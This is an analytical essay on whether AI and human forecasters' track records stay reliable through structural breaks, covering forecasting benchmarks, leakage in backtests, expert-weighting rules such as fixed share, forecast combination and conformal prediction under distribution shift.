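Past accuracy helped identify which bots to trust. In the spring, Metaculus picked its team of ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals didn't answer. The team averaged −1.25 on the questions the professionals also answered, and larger teams that included lower-ranked bots did clearly worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the top ten scored −0.26. The bots' ranking carried over from one set of questions to another, but both sets came from the same few months.

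### The human baseline

ForecastBench's human forecasts are more than two years old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made them on a single day in July 2024. AI systems have since answered entirely different questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the evidence for parity is stronger than the evidence for an AI lead. It announced a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, but all the ForecastBench comparisons above use the 2024 forecasts.

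Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes stronger objections, though the company sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely revised their forecasts, whereas discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, trained people forecast better in teams than alone, which supports this point. Metaculus's results don't rely on an old baseline, but its human team's forecast is a median calculated afterwards, so it may also miss some of the benefit of discussion.

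Repeated testing on ForecastBench also favours AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster's objection that developers test many systems every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by luck. If 20 slightly inferior systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one succeeded. The real chance is lower because systems that answer the same questions tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

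The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. One reader objected that this was unfair to the model, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than its individual members. The objection matters less now that the leading AI systems also combine several forecasts.

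Published scores can mislead people who compare them over time. Dominus found that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, on an index where higher is better. Their forecasts and their advantage over the market on each question hadn't changed. The score fell because ForecastBench had added harder questions to the pool it uses to set the scale.

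### Questions that suit machines

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. A program can calculate a base rate from many past values in seconds, so the Forecasting Research Institute regards the market questions as a better test of human-like skill. AI matched the superforecasters on data questions in May 2026, two months before Cassi's system passed them on market questions.

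Good Judgment replies that many market questions are also about data. It cites one about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can answer largely from climate records. Dominus also found that on half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, meaning traders already considered the outcome nearly certain. A forecaster can earn a good score on such questions without anticipating a change.

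Choosing harder subjects does affect how an AI forecaster compares with the market. Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's system against market prices on two sets of questions. On ForecastBench's market questions, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, where lower is better. On a second set of 1,610 forecasts, drawn from 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology and excluding sports and weather, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. Heavily traded markets also tend to have more accurate prices, so the change of subject may not fully explain the reversal.

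Metaculus reports its results by question format. In spring 2026, the bots averaged 2.5 points behind the professionals on yes-or-no questions and 5 behind on multiple-choice questions, but 3.5 ahead on numerical ones. There were only 9 multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions, and Metaculus advises against relying on these figures. They also don't show whether bots are worse at geopolitics than at economics.

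### Forecasts that start from a market price

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. A system can therefore score well by staying close to what other people think. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Alur and colleagues measured how much the price helps by running Bridgewater's system on ForecastBench's market questions with and without it.

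| Information available | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

When the model could see the market price but couldn't search, its adjustments made the forecasts less accurate than the price alone. With search, the system was more accurate than the price even when it couldn't see the price. However, these tests used past events, so some searches may have revealed the answer.

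Dominus collected 423,396 forecasts on market questions from 572 entries on ForecastBench, then tested whether any of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved questions beat the market. After correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because some entries will always look good by luck, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, 437 were clearly worse, which leaves 90 that might have been as good as the market. Two of those 90 looked significantly better, about as many as chance alone would produce.

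Those two were Cassi's system, which beat the market by 0.022 Brier points (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, who beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Other people had singled out both before the analysis, so Dominus argues that it is fair to judge them without the correction. On that basis, there is decent evidence that the best AI system adds information to the market price, but very little evidence that most other AI systems do.

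The test was harder than Dominus's description suggests. Each forecaster was scored against the price on the day forecasts were due, although he describes the comparison as being with the earlier price that forecasters saw. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the earlier one. Dominus also estimated the score for copying the earlier price, and about a quarter of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard beat it, but he didn't test whether luck could explain their leads.

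Other evidence on this point is mixed. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, found that general-purpose models added almost nothing to market prices over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that larger models were no better. Superforecasters added far more in the one round with human forecasts. But Alur and colleagues found that combining forecasts from Bridgewater's system with market prices was more accurate than the prices alone, even on the busy markets where the system was worse than the market. A less accurate forecaster can improve a combined forecast if it makes different mistakes.

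The more a system relies on market prices, the more it will tend to repeat the market's errors during a structural break. *Not So Fast* summarises a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment contrasts this with March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and traders decided that interest rates would stop rising. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. This is a single episode, chosen by a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, and there is no AI forecast from the time to compare with theirs.

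Many questions that arise during a break have no prediction market. A minister who asks about the chance of a banking crisis under a new policy probably can't look up a price, so the relevant record is the adviser's record on forecasts made without prices. ForecastBench's own general-purpose models, which have no search tools, score 68.1 on its market questions when given the market price and 51.5 without it, compared with 50 for always answering 50 percent.

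### Leakage in tests on past events

Researchers could learn about breaks much faster by testing AI on past events. The difficulty is leakage, in which the forecaster has access to information from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues give the example of a model asked to forecast, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. An ordinary search for analysis of the share price may return an article that mentions the answer, even if the search tool is set to exclude later articles, because websites update pages and often misstate their dates.

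Bridgewater estimates that about 1.65 percent of the search results in its tests leaked information about the answer. The rate is low, but each forecast uses many results. If each forecast used 20 and leaks were independent, 28 percent of forecasts would include at least one. Bridgewater's system beat the superforecasters by only 0.0034 on the first version of ForecastBench, and perfect answers to 3 percent of the questions would be enough to create that lead. Leakage could therefore explain the lead, but this doesn't show that it did, because many leaks reveal much less than the answer.

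Live forecasts avoid the problem. Bridgewater's system scored 0.10 on 64 live markets in August 2025, but *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that this sample was too small to distinguish the system's performance from the market's. The review also describes an earlier claim that an AI system had beaten a human crowd on 177 past questions, which did not hold up on a different set of questions.

A model can also leak information from its own training data. A 2026 model asked to forecast the economy of 2020 as if it were still 2019 has to ignore what it has learned about the pandemic, and models are bad at this. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers told models to pretend that they didn't know the outcomes and still found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores. The problem is probably worst for famous breaks, because so many later documents describe them.

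### Ageing models

Using only questions from after the knowledge cutoff prevents this leakage, but the model's knowledge becomes more out of date each month. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports results from Daily Oracle, a benchmark based on daily news. Over four years, models' accuracy fell by 21.5 percent on true-or-false questions and 11.3 percent on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models recent articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Part of the decline may come from leakage, if the models had already read about the earliest events in the test.

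News may not fully make up for a model's outdated knowledge. Suppose a model learned from its training data that governments in a certain region fall in 10 percent of years, but the rate has since risen to 40 percent. The model then finds a report that is three times as likely to appear when a government is about to fall as when it is not. If the model interprets the report correctly, it will raise its forecast from 10 percent to only 25 percent, whereas starting from the correct rate would have brought it to 67 percent.

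Developers can replace an ageing model with one that has more recent knowledge, but the new model needs its own track record. ForecastBench adds a new system to its main leaderboard only after 50 days, so that enough questions have resolved for a stable ranking. By the time a model has a record of several years, it will be badly out of date, and its developer will probably have stopped using it.

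None of these comparisons separates questions affected by a structural break from the rest. The closest evidence is Lu and colleagues' test on COVID-19 variants, in which an unchanged language model became much less accurate when one form of Omicron replaced another. The model predicted only whether COVID-19 hospital admissions would rise or fall, so the test can't show how a general AI forecaster would handle a war or a financial crisis.

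### Models that know only the past

A better test would use models trained only on text from before a certain date. If a model's training data end in 2006, its forecasts can't draw on information about the 2008 financial crisis, however researchers phrase the question. Economists have built small models of this kind, such as ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, to predict share prices from old news without hindsight. Predicting the next day's share prices is a much narrower task than forecasting through a structural break, but the same approach could work for both.

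Researchers could train one model on text up to 2006 and test it on the 2008 financial crisis, and train another on text up to 2019 and test it on the Covid-19 pandemic. Each model would answer questions from the calm months before the event and from the months after it began, and would receive each week's news. The results would show how far accuracy fell, how quickly it recovered, and whether the best model before the break was still the best afterwards. Researchers could compare the models with a no-change forecast and, for growth and inflation, with the forecasts that professional economists made at the time.

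AI forecasters could help with the shortage of structural breaks, because researchers could test the same AI method on dozens of historical wars, crises and epidemics, far more than any human forecaster sees in a career.

Hindsight could still enter through the choice of questions. Asking a model trained only on text up to 2006 whether Lehman Brothers will fail reveals that this bank is worth worrying about. A fairer test would choose questions by a fixed rule, such as asking about every large bank. Less text survives from earlier periods, so models trained on it will usually be weaker than current ones. A poor result might come from that general weakness, and a good result would be evidence for a method that developers may no longer use.

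### Conditional questions and AI progress

Decisions during a break often depend on conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to unemployment if a government taxed automation. Alexander reported in November 2026 that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on conditional questions and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The models did not seem to fully understand the task. Experts told him that AI has probably improved since then but is still worse than the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

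The institute is also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building a civilization. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and replay it many times to see how often each outcome follows. They could study breaks the same way by changing one of the game's rules halfway through. A break in a game is much simpler than one in the world, but researchers could repeat it hundreds of times and would know the true probabilities.

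AI forecasters did badly on at least one test of predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If the proofs announced that autumn count, a 5 percent forecast has a Brier score of 0.90. One event can't show that AI forecasters are generally bad at predicting AI progress, and Alexander notes that some experts doubt there is a special problem with forecasting AI. But human forecasters have a similar record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated recent progress most.

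People also seem to have underestimated progress in AI forecasting. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The predicted dates now look too late, though they could still be right because parity is not a clear win.

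### Whether there is a ceiling

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted in 2025 that AI would not be able to forecast geopolitical events such as elections much better than trained people, especially teams. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance and that people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

Suppose a team has a Brier score of 0.09 on a set of elections, and 0.08 of that comes from chance. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would score only 0.01 better. By the earlier calculation, detecting a gap that small would take about 1,600 questions.

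But the lowest error a forecaster can achieve depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who sees the first of two coin tosses can forecast the pair better than someone who sees neither, even though both tosses are random. AI can gather information that people would rarely have time to find. De Neufville describes an AI agent that read Amharic election results for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travel. If more reading reveals more about what will happen, AI can achieve a lower error than people can.

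So far the prediction has held, although the evidence for it has weakened. The question in *AI and Its Consequences* was whether, by the end of November 2026, AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people working without AI at geopolitical forecasting. In the summer, the best bot outscored six of Metaculus's ten professionals, but the two sides' combined forecasts scored almost the same, and the questions were not only about geopolitics. We would expect a near tie if both sides had reached a ceiling, but also if AI were passing through the human level on its way to a clear lead. Another year or two of results should help distinguish the two explanations.

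People are also still improving. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on the older model GPT-4 Turbo improved people's accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. People can also forecast more accurately than market prices, at least on elections. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races. One race was still undecided, but its result would not change who was ahead. The races all took place on the same day, so they amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests, and the comparison included no AI forecaster.

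A ceiling on forecasting accuracy measured in a calm period may not apply after a break. While an event's frequency stays the same, if two forecasters both know it, neither can do better. Once the frequency jumps, the one who notices first will score much better. AI could gain a large lead just after a break if it adapted faster than people, or fall far behind if it kept relying on old base rates.

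## Rules for shifting trust between forecasters

Someone who consults several forecasters can combine their forecasts and shift weight toward whoever has been most accurate, without knowing in advance who will cope best with a break. Computer scientists have studied rules for doing this since the late 1980s under the name "prediction with expert advice", where an expert can be any source of forecasts, including a simple formula. Some of these rules have guarantees that hold even when the world changes, but the guarantees are weaker than they may seem.

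### Exponential weights

The best-known rule starts by giving every forecaster the same weight. After each question, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by

exp(−η × loss)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The loss can be the Brier score on that question, and η (eta) sets how strongly the weights respond to it. The weighted COVID-19 ensembles used a similar formula.

Suppose two forecasters have equal weight and η is 2. One gives an event an 80 percent chance, the other gives it 30 percent, and the event happens. Their losses are 0.04 and 0.49, so their new weights are 71 and 29 percent. If they give the next event chances of 60 and 20 percent, the combined forecast is 48 percent.

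With N forecasters, T questions and losses between 0 and 1, the total loss of the combined forecast exceeds that of the best single forecaster by at most

√((T/2) ln N)

if η is √(8 ln N / T). *MetaCURL* (2024), a machine-learning paper, restates this standard result. For 10 forecasters and 1,000 questions, the limit is about 34, or 0.034 per question. For 10,000 questions it is about 107, or only 0.011 per question. Someone who doesn't know how many questions there will be can lower η as they accumulate. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proved a limit of √(T ln N) for that case, or 48 for the first 1,000 questions.

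The limit is much lower for the Brier score. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007) showed in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* that with η = 2 and a slightly different way of combining the forecasts, the excess never rises above (ln N)/2, however many questions there are. For 10 forecasters that is 1.15 points in total, and no rule can guarantee a lower limit. They tested the method on eight bookmakers' odds for 6,473 English football matches and four bookmakers' odds for 10,087 tennis matches. Its total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker, even though some bookmakers did poorly.

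These guarantees require no assumptions about how outcomes arise, so a structural break can't invalidate them. But they only limit how much worse the combined forecast can score than the best individual forecaster. If a break leaves the best of ten forecasters with an average Brier score of 0.40, the general guarantee is only that the combined forecast will score no worse than about 0.434, while always saying 50 percent would score 0.25. Including "always 50 percent" as an eleventh forecaster is an easy precaution that lowers the guaranteed limit to about 0.285. That prevents a disaster, but a forecast that scored 0.285 would still be useless to a finance minister.

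### How a long record becomes a burden

The guarantee also compares the combined forecast with a single forecaster over the whole period, but a different forecaster may be best after a break. Suppose A's loss is 0.05 lower than B's on each of 200 questions, and η is 2. A's weight is then exp(2 × 0.05 × 200) ≈ 485 million times B's. A break then reverses the gap, so B's loss is 0.05 lower on every later question.

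Each new question reduces A's advantage in weight by about 10 percent, so B needs another 200 questions to catch up. B still has less than 0.01 percent of the weight after 100 questions and doesn't reach 10 percent until the 179th. The combined forecast is therefore almost identical to A's for months or years after B has become the better forecaster.

The guarantee holds throughout. After 400 questions, A and B have the same total loss, and the combined forecast has done about as well as either. But someone who had switched from A to B at the break would be 10 points ahead.

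### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, set a harder target. They divided the questions into segments, each with its own best forecaster, and looked for a rule that would do nearly as well as someone who knew when to switch and to whom. Their solution, called fixed share, adds one step to exponential weights. After each update, the rule takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among all the forecasters:

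new weight = α/N + (1 − α) × updated weight

With two forecasters and a share of 1 percent, each receives 0.5 percent of the total after every question. In the example of A and B, B's weight falls during the calm period until it reaches 5 percent, where this top-up balances what B loses on each question. When the gap reverses, B starts from 5 percent instead of two billionths and overtakes A after 24 questions. A longer calm period would not delay this recovery. After 2,000 calm questions, fixed share would still need 24 questions to recover, while plain exponential weights would need another 2,000.

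The drawback is that 5 percent of the weight stays on the worse forecaster in calm times, which adds at most 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025 points, of loss per question. The table shows each of three methods' total loss beyond that of whichever forecaster was better at the time. Each method's loss is the weighted average of the two forecasters' losses, which slightly overstates the loss of a combined forecast.

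| Method | 200 calm questions | 200 after the reversal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential weights | 0.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Fixed share, 1% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Equal weights throughout | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Reducing the share to 0.1 percent cuts the loss in calm periods to roughly a tenth, about 0.00026 points per question, but only doubles the recovery time, to 47 questions. Weights grow by multiplication, so starting from a tenth of the weight adds a fixed number of questions to the recovery.

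Real scores are much noisier than those in the example. If the gap between A and B varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.20, B could need far more or far fewer than 24 questions. B would also gain weight through lucky streaks in calm times, which would increase the accuracy lost by keeping some weight on B.

Fixed share also has a guarantee, and it too is relative. For the Brier score and similar losses, Herbster and Warmuth's limit rises with the number of changes of leader, but only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters and of the average number of questions between changes. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, give a limit for any losses between 0 and 1. With ideal settings, it is about 98 points for 10 forecasters, 1,000 questions and one change of leader. That is nearly three times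 the limit for exponential weights, but it is measured against someone who switched forecasters at exactly the right moment.

### Discounting old scores

Another solution is to give old scores less weight. If every earlier loss counts for 2 percent less with each new question, A's lead over B can't grow beyond 0.05/0.02, or 2.5 points, however long the calm period lasts. After the reversal, B draws level in 35 questions, the time a score takes to lose half its weight. A cruder version ignores all scores before a cutoff. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025), for instance, compares weights based on a full sample with weights based on only the latest 24 months.

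A short memory makes small differences in skill hard to detect. With a 2 percent discount, an average score is only about as precise as an ordinary average of 99 questions. A forecaster who is truly worse by 0.02 would therefore still be ahead about one time in six, as after 100 questions in the earlier example, even after answering thousands. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that guarantees become useful only if the total weight on past questions keeps growing. With a constant 2 percent discount, that total can never exceed the weight of 50 undiscounted questions.

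The right discount depends on how often the ranking changes, and a record from before the first break contains no information about that.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

A simple average of forecasts often does better than one with fitted weights. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after finding it in forecasts of output growth for seven countries. It seems puzzling because a fitting method can produce equal weights, and should do so if they are best.

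The usual explanation for why equal weights can beat fitted ones is that the best weights improve the forecast only slightly, and errors in estimating them outweigh that improvement. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. The best combination gives the first forecaster 54.5 percent of the weight and has a mean squared error of 0.5455. Equal weights have an error of 0.55, less than 1 percent worse. Estimating the weights from n past outcomes adds about 0.5455/n to the error of the best combination, so fitted weights are more accurate than equal weights only after about 120 outcomes.

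Weights are even harder to fit when forecasters share errors. In *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, Lee and Seregina (2023) find shared errors in the growth forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey. If both forecasters in the example also share an error with a variance of 3, no weighting can remove it. The shared error also makes the best weights harder to estimate, so fitted weights need about 780 outcomes to beat equal weights.

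Weights matter much more when forecasters differ widely in accuracy. If two forecasters have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, the best combination has an error variance of 0.8 and the simple average 1.25, so fitting the weights improves accuracy almost immediately. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that simple averages look robust partly because researchers usually remove poor forecasters before averaging. Adding one bad or redundant forecaster can substantially change how well the average performs. They also suspect publication bias, because researchers have little reason to emphasise a simple average when it does badly.

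Qian and colleagues add that people often choose too ambitious a goal when setting the weights. Matching the best single forecaster is a modest goal, and with N forecasters and T questions, estimating the weights for it adds an error of roughly (ln N)/T per question. Finding the combination that beats every individual forecaster adds roughly N ln(1 + T/N)/T when there are many questions. With 10 forecasters and 1,000 questions, the second error is about 20 times the first. If one forecaster already uses all the relevant information, the more ambitious goal offers no benefit. They recommend treating the simple average as one more candidate, so that a cautious rule can learn to rely on it.

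In the worst case, even a cautious rule can do worse than a simple average of the forecasts. Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues give an example in *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average*, where two forecasters take turns being completely right and completely wrong. After every odd-numbered question, exponential weights favour the forecaster who was just right and is about to be wrong. After every even-numbered question, the two have equal weight again. Over 1,000 questions, with η set by the standard formula, the combined forecast loses about 9 points more than the simple average. The weighted COVID-19 ensemble had similar trouble near the peaks of waves.

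According to Even-Dar and colleagues, including the average as an extra forecaster doesn't remove this problem in the worst case. They propose staying close to the average at first and responding more strongly to differences in accuracy only after the best forecaster is well ahead of the average. This rule never falls behind the average by more than a fixed amount, and its limit on how far it can fall behind the best forecaster is only somewhat looser than the usual one.

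More recent work has had limited success in beating equal averages. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network to combine two forecasting methods. The network beat an equal average of the two in about 49 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

### When breaks explain the puzzle

The puzzle can arise without breaks, as it does for the two forecasters whose error variances stay at 1 and 1.2. A break can make it worse by changing which forecaster is better, since the fitted weights then favour the wrong one. Qian and colleagues find in simulations that simple averages can beat more complicated methods when the process that generates outcomes changes. They also cite a 2013 study of professional forecasters in which some fitted methods looked promising, but the improvement became doubtful once the data included a financial crisis.

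Many breaks don't have this effect. If a recession adds the same error to every forecast, the best weights stay the same, although they become harder to estimate. If a break permanently ruins one forecaster's accuracy, the simple average loses more accuracy than a method that learns to ignore that person. In the table above, equal weights and plain exponential weights each lost 10 points overall, but equal weights lost 5 of those points before the break. A simple average protects against trusting the wrong forecaster, and its disadvantage is greatest when one forecaster stays better than the others for a long time.

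Lee and Seregina let forecasters' weights differ between regimes, such as recessions and normal times, and report better forecasts than with equal weights on the European Central Bank's survey data. Because their method uses only past breaks, it could help in a recession that resembles earlier ones, but it has no weights for a kind of regime missing from the data.

### Prediction intervals without exchangeability

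A track record can also indicate how much uncertainty to attach to a forecast. Conformal prediction does this by measuring how far past forecasts were from the outcomes. With 99 past errors, a 90 percent interval extends above and below the new forecast by the 90th smallest error. If past and future cases are exchangeable, the interval will contain the outcome at least 90 percent of the time, even if the forecasting method is poor, though a poor method will produce wider intervals.

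Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much of this guarantee survives when cases aren't exchangeable. Their method gives each past error a weight, chosen in advance and usually larger for recent errors. If the cases are independent,

lost coverage ≤ 2 × sum of (weight × distance from the new case)

The weights of the past cases add up to slightly less than 1 because the new case also receives a share. The distance, called total variation, is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old process and its probability under the new one. It is 0 if the processes are identical and 1 if their outcomes never overlap. Old data do little harm if they come from a similar process or have little weight.

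If each error counts for 1 percent less than the one after it and a break happened k outcomes ago, coverage falls by at most 0.99^k, even if the old and new processes have nothing in common. Immediately after the break, this limit is 100 percentage points, so the method guarantees nothing. The limit falls to 37 points after 100 outcomes and below 10 after 230.

A faster decay shortens the wait but widens the intervals, because they depend on fewer past errors. With a decay of 5 percent, the possible loss falls below 10 points after 45 outcomes. With a decay of 10 percent, there is too little usable data for a 90 percent interval, so the method returns an infinitely wide one, which is certain to contain the outcome but gives the user no information.

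Intervals usually do better than these worst cases. Barber and colleagues simulated 2,000 outcomes in which the underlying relationship changed suddenly twice. Standard 90 percent intervals contained the outcome 83.5 percent of the time overall, but coverage fell steeply after each change. Weighting the errors so that each counted 1 percent less than the next more recent one raised coverage to 88.4 percent but made the intervals wider. Using the same weights to fit the forecasting model as well raised coverage to 90.6 percent and made the intervals about 30 percent narrower than the standard ones, because the model had adapted to the changes.

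Australian electricity data from the late 1990s showed a similar pattern. Standard intervals covered 85.2 percent of outcomes, compared with 89.3 percent when older data got less weight in both the model fit and the intervals. When the same data were shuffled into random order, which makes them exchangeable, every method covered about 90 percent, so the shortfall came from changes over time.

The bound can't serve as a warning, because nobody can calculate it before the new data arrive. Suppose forecast errors follow a normal distribution and a break doubles their standard deviation. The old 90 percent interval will then contain the outcome only 59 percent of the time, a loss of 31 percentage points. With equal weights and a long record, a slightly tighter version of the bound allows a loss of up to 54 percentage points. But both calculations use the new standard deviation, and at the time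 of the break a forecaster knows only the old one. The new one might be twice or ten times as large, or it might be half as large, which would make the interval too wide instead of too narrow.

The first few outcomes help only a little, because many processes could have produced them. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that if a new case bears no resemblance to the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. They consider it an open question whether a method could detect from the data that its guarantee is failing. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, also suggests giving recent data more weight, which is a judgment about how the world tends to change rather than a measurement of the next change.

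*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound by replacing total variation with the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new errors, which is often much smaller. The tighter bound still requires knowing the distribution of the new errors.

### Quick and relevant outcomes

All of these methods adjust to a break using outcomes that come after it. In the example of A and B, fixed share needed 24 such outcomes. That takes less than six months with weekly outcomes, six years with quarterly figures for economic growth, and 24 years with yearly outcomes, by which time another break may have happened.

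Asking more questions at once helps less than it seems to, because questions from the same weeks provide overlapping evidence. If the gaps between forecasters' scores have a correlation of 0.05 across questions, 24 simultaneous questions provide only as much evidence as about 11 independent ones.

Outcomes are also less useful when they arrive late. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) adds about half of the latest error to the next combined forecast. This is a milder form of the correction that economists use after location shifts. On 1953 data for airline travel, averaging two forecasts lowered the mean squared error from 188 for the better one to 150, and the correction lowered it to 103. The correction also often improved the average forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, and it made fitted weights competitive with simple averages. But the benefit largely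 disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead, where the latest known error was already a year old.

The outcomes must also be relevant to the decision. During the pandemic, a model's accuracy on deaths was a poor guide to its accuracy on cases, even though both sets of results arrived every week. After a policy change, a finance minister may go years without a banking crisis to test advisers' forecasts. The minister could instead score advisers on monthly loan defaults or bank share prices, which would quickly show who was adapting to the new conditions in those markets. To use that ranking for crises, the minister would have to assume that the link between defaults and crises had survived the break.

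## Whether AI advisers' records should count in a transition AI is causing

A minister can shift trust between advisers only as fast as relevant outcomes arrive. AI advisers have an advantage here because they can answer far more questions than people can. But they have weaknesses that human advisers only partly share, and several of these get worse when AI is causing the change.

### The case for trust

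Suppose an AI adviser answers 500 short-term questions a week, and the differences between its scores and a rival's have a correlation of 0.05 within each week and none between weeks. Each week then provides as much evidence as about 19 independent questions. A lead of 0.045 Brier points, like the superforecasters' lead over trained teams, would take about a month to establish, and a lead of 0.02 about five months. A human panel that answers 20 questions a month would need about eight months for the larger lead and more than three years for the smaller one. In practice, results in different weeks are correlated, so all these times are too short, but an AI adviser could still rebuild a record after a break much sooner than people could.

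AI forecasts are also cheap and fast. Astral Codex Ten describes asking an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of superforecasters might have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. The AI cited 212 sources and gave a 7 percent chance. A second company's system, Preseen, gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Nobody will know who was right until 2040.

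*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that an AI system could build up a strong forecasting record, answer hard questions that people can check later, and help governments anticipate the effects of their choices. Researchers can also test AI methods on past events, which they can't do with people who remember what happened.

Finally, an adviser only has to be better than the alternatives. If a break worsens an AI adviser's expected Brier score from 0.10 to 0.20, the minister should still prefer it to a panel of economists whose score has worsened to 0.22. The economists' records also predate the break. Nobody has a record on the largest questions about AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that we can't score anyone's forecasts of when artificial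 general intelligence will arrive, because it hasn't arrived.

This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a minister can also rely less on forecasts altogether. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on how likely they are. A minister who doubts every adviser can hold larger reserves or choose policies that are easy to reverse. An AI adviser therefore has to be better than the economists and good enough to justify giving up some of that protection.

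### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast of a banking crisis may affect whether one happens, while a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call forecasts performative when they influence the outcomes they predict. In one of their examples, a bank decides that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a prediction of light traffic on a road draws drivers to it.

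Suppose a government takes more precautions when its adviser announces a higher risk of a crisis. If the adviser announces a probability p, the real probability becomes

0.6 − 0.5p

The forecast is accurate only if p = 0.6 − 0.5p, which means p = 0.4.

| Announced probability | Real probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.45 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.27 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
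| 42.5% | 38.75% | 0.239 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.30 |

An adviser who announces a 60 percent chance of a crisis prevents more crises than one who announces 40 percent, but gets a worse Brier score. The higher warning might still be a bad idea, because precautions cost money. The Brier score measures neither the crises prevented nor the cost of the precautions.

An adviser could find the accurate forecast by trial and error. If it announces a 60 percent risk of a crisis, crises happen 30 percent of the time. If it then announces 30 percent, they happen 45 percent of the time, so its next two forecasts are 45 and then 37.5 percent. Each error is half the size of the last, and the forecasts settle at 40 percent. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges if outcomes don't react too strongly to the forecasts. In this example, the errors would grow if each extra point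 of announced risk lowered the real risk by more than a point.

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose the government prevents every crisis that its adviser rates as more than 50 percent likely and ignores the rest, which all happen. Then any forecast above 50 percent is too high, and any other forecast is too low. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

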